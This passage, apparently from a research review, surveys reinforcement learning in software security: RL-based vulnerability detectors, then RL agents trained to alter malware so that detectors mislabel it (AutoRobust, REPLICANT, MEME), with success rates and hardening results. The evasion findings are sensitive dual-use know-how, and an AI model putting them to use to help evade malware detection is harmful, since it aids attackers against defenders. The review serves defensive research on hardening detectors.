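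Policy gradients can also train a model to recognise vulnerable code without running it. Three of the 21 studies that Caro Vásquez and colleagues reviewed do this, all with methods simpler than PPO. None of the 21 lists GRPO as its algorithm.

The ProRLearn system (2024) uses CodeBERT, a language model for program code, to label whole C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. Its reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Because there are only two labels, the reward always reveals the correct answer, and no later decision depends on the label. Caro Vásquez and colleagues therefore consider the method close to ordinary supervised learning. Replacing its policy gradient algorithm with PPO would not change this similarity.

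RLFD (2025) has a better reason to use reinforcement learning. It goes through a function line by line, deciding whether to mark each line as vulnerable and taking its earlier decisions into account. The reward comes at the end and depends on how well the marked lines match the vulnerable ones. If lines 10 and 11 are vulnerable and the model marks lines 11 and 12, the two sets share one of three lines, so the overlap is 0.33. The reward also includes a penalty for poor ranking. No single decision determines the reward, so the model has to learn which combinations of marks score well.

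The third system, DeepEXE (2024), examines compiled programs. It reached state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks, including Juliet, a large collection of artificial examples. Caro Vásquez and colleagues warn that training on Juliet may teach a model to recognise artificial patterns.

Few of the reviewed studies tested their systems on software projects or types of vulnerability that were absent from training, and the RLFD paper acknowledges that its system may not transfer well. The review also concludes that reinforcement learning does not beat strong supervised models at labelling whole functions. It is more promising for locating the vulnerable lines, as RLFD does.

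By late 2026, general-purpose language models could do much more than label code. For example, the two OpenAI models succeeded on the AI Security Institute's test network. That test used running systems rather than labelled code, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the detectors. A specialised detector could still be useful for scanning a large amount of code quickly and cheaply, but the best general-purpose models can also investigate whether a suspected weakness is real.

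## What do experiments on evading malware detectors show?

Trained agents get past most malware detectors in published tests, but agents that choose at random from the same list of changes often do too. In the largest comparison, a PPO agent got 79% of samples past the detectors, compared with 59% for random choice. Retraining a detector on such samples makes it much harder to evade, provided attackers use only the kinds of change it was retrained on.

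### Why researchers attack detectors

A malware detector is a program that labels other programs as malicious or benign, often with a model trained on known examples. A malware author may be able to alter a program so that its label changes but its behaviour doesn't. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that automating the search for such alterations reveals a detector's weaknesses and produces evasive samples on which its developers can retrain it. In the paper's own test, this retraining, called adversarial training, reduced the success rate of a new attack from 12% to 8%.

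The agent begins with a sample that the detector labels as malware. At each step it applies one change from a fixed list and earns a reward if the detector's malware score falls or its label changes. Some agents edit the program itself, and others edit a record of its behaviour. The episode ends when the detector labels the sample benign or the agent runs out of steps.

Reinforcement learning suits this task because the list of possible changes can be limited to those that leave the program working. The usual way to fool an image classifier is to calculate which small changes to its input numbers would alter the classification. But a malware detector's input numbers summarise a program, and an altered summary may not correspond to any program that runs.

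### AutoRobust

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used this approach to harden a detection model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The researchers collected reports on 17,600 malicious and 8,600 benign Windows programs. Their method, AutoRobust, then repeated two steps 15 times.

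1. A newly trained agent edits reports on malware until the detector misjudges them.
2. The detector trains on a mixture of original and edited reports.

The next table gives the success rates for a final round of attacks, which used reports new to both the detector and the agent. One version of the detector separated malware from benign programs, and the other also identified the malware family. The comparison method, gradient-based hardening, trains on altered input numbers that may not match any real program.

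| Detector's task | Limit on changes | No hardening | Gradient-based hardening | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | Lower | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malicious or benign | Higher | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Malware family | Lower | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Malware family | Higher | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Hardening the detector did not reduce its accuracy on unedited reports, which stayed at about 99%. But the malware came from only three families, chosen partly because they act maliciously even without an internet connection. A more varied collection would probably have been harder to classify.

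The agents edited reports rather than programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that building and running a new program after every change would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They checked by hand that the changes were possible in real programs. They point out that this approach favours the defender, who needs only realistic reports, while an attacker needs a working program.

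AutoRobust has a theoretical guarantee that limits the probability that an attack succeeds. The guarantee applies to one trained detector and one fixed list of changes, and it assumes that the agent has found the best possible attack. That assumption is hard to check, for the same reason that exploitability is hard to measure. In the experiment, agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, so the researchers trained new ones from scratch each time. A detector that resists one policy can still be vulnerable to another that uses the same changes.

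The paper's preprints describe the agent's rewards and several of its settings but do not name its learning algorithm. The results therefore support using reinforcement learning to generate training examples, but they do not show anything about PPO in particular.

### How well does random action do?

McFadden and colleagues later rebuilt the AutoRobust task with PPO and a different detector for their survey of pitfalls. They compared an agent that had access to the detector's internal state, one that did not, and one that picked its changes at random. The comparison covered 20 runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

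Choosing actions at random already worked well. Trained policies could outperform it, but McFadden and colleagues conclude that much of the performance came from the list of actions alone. Access to the detector's internals did not reliably help, since some agents struggled to learn the task even with full information. The survey plots these results without giving the numbers, so the size of the trained policies' advantage is uncertain. The agents also trained for far fewer steps than the survey's MiniCAGE defenders, and longer training might have increased that advantage.

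The people who write the list of permitted changes already have some idea of what fools a detector, so the system contains that knowledge before training starts. A paper that reports only the trained agent's success rate credits PPO with the effects of both the list and the training. If a trained agent succeeds 80% of the time and an agent that chooses changes at random succeeds 60% of the time, training has added 20 percentage points. Readers can't calculate that difference without the random agent's result.

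McFadden and colleagues surveyed 66 security papers and found that 15 did not clearly show that the trained agent improved on what the environment alone made possible. Another 18 showed this only in part. Six of those first 15 acknowledged the problem but did not try to separate the sources of the improvement. Creating samples that evade detection was one of the two most common tasks in the survey, with 15 papers.

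### Measuring what learning adds

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, includes the missing comparison. It trained a hierarchical PPO agent to evade seven Android malware detectors. An upper policy decides whether to submit the sample to the detector or change it further, and a lower policy chooses the change. The detector returns only its verdict, without a score. The agent is trained against a stand-in detector, which was built using different training data from the real one.

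The researchers gave nearly all the attackers the same list of changes and allowed each at most 20 submissions per sample. The random agent used REPLICANT's environment, including a mask that removes pointless or conflicting changes. The table shows averages over 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, with ten seeds for each.

| Attacker | Method | Samples that got past the detector | Average submissions per sample |
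|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | Hierarchical PPO | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| MEME | PPO | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| MAB-Malware | Bandit | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Best of three Android attacks without a learned policy | Separate search for each sample | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Best of three DQN designs | DQN variant | 59.7% | 11.0 |
| Random | No learning | 59.4% | 10.4 |

With learning, REPLICANT's success rate was 19.4 percentage points higher than with random choice, and it needed three fewer submissions per sample. Random choice still achieved about three-quarters of REPLICANT's success rate with learning, and it matched or beat several published attacks. Some of those attacks normally use the target's confidence scores but had to rely on the stand-in's scores here, so the test does not show how they perform under the conditions they were designed for.

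Attackers trained with PPO took the top two places, though even a bandit algorithm came within two points of MEME. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the learned attackers had different rewards and amounts of training, and REPLICANT trained for much longer than the others. The researchers also adapted the five earlier reinforcement learning designs from Windows malware.

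The value of learning also varied by detector, so a single average hides cases in which the learned policy accounted for most of the success. When the stand-in had the same design and inputs as the target, random choice got past one detector 82.6% of the time, leaving little room for improvement, and REPLICANT got past it 99.9% of the time. Against another detector, which was itself trained with PPO, random choice succeeded only 16.8% of the time, while REPLICANT succeeded 90.2% of the time.

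These rates describe only malware that every detector caught in its original form. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of unaltered malware from the following year. For those detectors, keeping up with new malware was at least as serious a problem as evasion. The results also depend on which apps researchers count as malware. With a stricter definition, the success rate rose to 94.1% for REPLICANT and 81.8% for random choice, which reduced the gap to about 12 points.

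### Practising on a stand-in

Submitting many samples to a real detector is slow and may attract attention. Rigaki and Garcia's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with MEME* trains a second model to imitate the target detector. MEME's agent can then practise on the imitation and query the real detector only to collect training data and test the results.

In the comparison above, MEME needed about two fewer submissions per sample than random choice, and its success rate was 14 percentage points higher. However, the researchers gave every attacker a ready-made stand-in and skipped the stage in which MEME builds its own. The result measures MEME's PPO agent, but not how many queries MEME saves by imitating the detector.

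The REPLICANT study also tested how well evasive samples and the policy that produced them transfer from a stand-in detector to a real target. Samples that had evaded the stand-in also evaded the target 43.3% of the time. When the policy kept modifying each sample using the target's verdicts, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. It still succeeded 73.0% of the time when the two detectors differed in design, inputs and training period, so keeping a detector's design secret gives limited protection.

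This comparison favours the policy, which could submit each sample up to 20 times, while a finished sample had one chance. The policy needed nearly three submissions on average to overtake the finished samples. A defender that noticed repeated submissions of similar files could therefore remove much of the policy's advantage, although the study did not test this.

### Do hardened detectors resist other attackers?

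McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT to harden the seven detectors, in 15 rounds like AutoRobust's. They hardened another set against a "greedy" attacker, which always picks the change that looks most useful at each step. They then tested both sets against both attackers, which now had full access to the detectors' scores. The table shows the average success rates.

| Detectors hardened against | PPO attacker succeeds | Greedy attacker succeeds |
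|---|---|---|
| PPO attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening the detectors against the PPO attacker also protected them from the greedy attacker, which they had not trained against. The greedy attacker still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one detector, but averaged about 10% against the other six. Hardening against the greedy attacker worked less well and left the simplest detector completely vulnerable even to that attacker.

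McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of changes each attacker tries. The greedy attacker keeps returning to a few changes, while a PPO agent tries many combinations as it learns. The hardening process collects successful samples throughout training, including early on, when the policy is still close to random, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from random exploration. Hardening detectors on random changes would help to separate the two, but the study did not include this comparison.

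However, *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes a different way of generating training data, concludes from an earlier study that combining several attack methods during hardening did not make the detector robust to a broader range of future malware. The two findings are compatible if variety helps only within a given list of changes.

REPLICANT hardened new detectors using half of the permitted changes, then gave the attacker the full list. The PPO attacker's success rate was 8.7% when it had the same half as the defender and 91.3% when it had the full list. Against detectors hardened against the greedy attacker, it succeeded 96.1% of the time. The "unseen attacker" in the earlier table had a new strategy but no new changes to use, so it was a much easier test for the detectors.

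In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), hardening also did not reliably carry over between more distant kinds of attack. The paper tested two attacks, neither of which used PPO. One altered the detector's input numbers directly, and the other used tree search to choose changes to the malware. Training against the tree search gave no protection from the numerical attack, and training against the numerical attack did not consistently help against the tree search. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks on network-intrusion detectors from 56% to 25%, but its effects were also uneven.

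Unlike AutoRobust's hardening, REPLICANT's reduced ordinary performance at first. In the first month, the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. Over three years, the hardened detectors averaged 29.5 and the originals 26.7. Both had become poor at recognising new malware, so detectors need regular updates, hardened or not.

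Monthly retraining can undo some of the hardening. Retraining on newly labelled apps raised the hardened detectors' three-year average F1 score to 47.9, but it also raised the PPO attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly generated evasive samples to each monthly update reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.6% and raised the average F1 score to 49.0. The attacker kept the same policy throughout this test and would probably have succeeded more often if it had also retrained.
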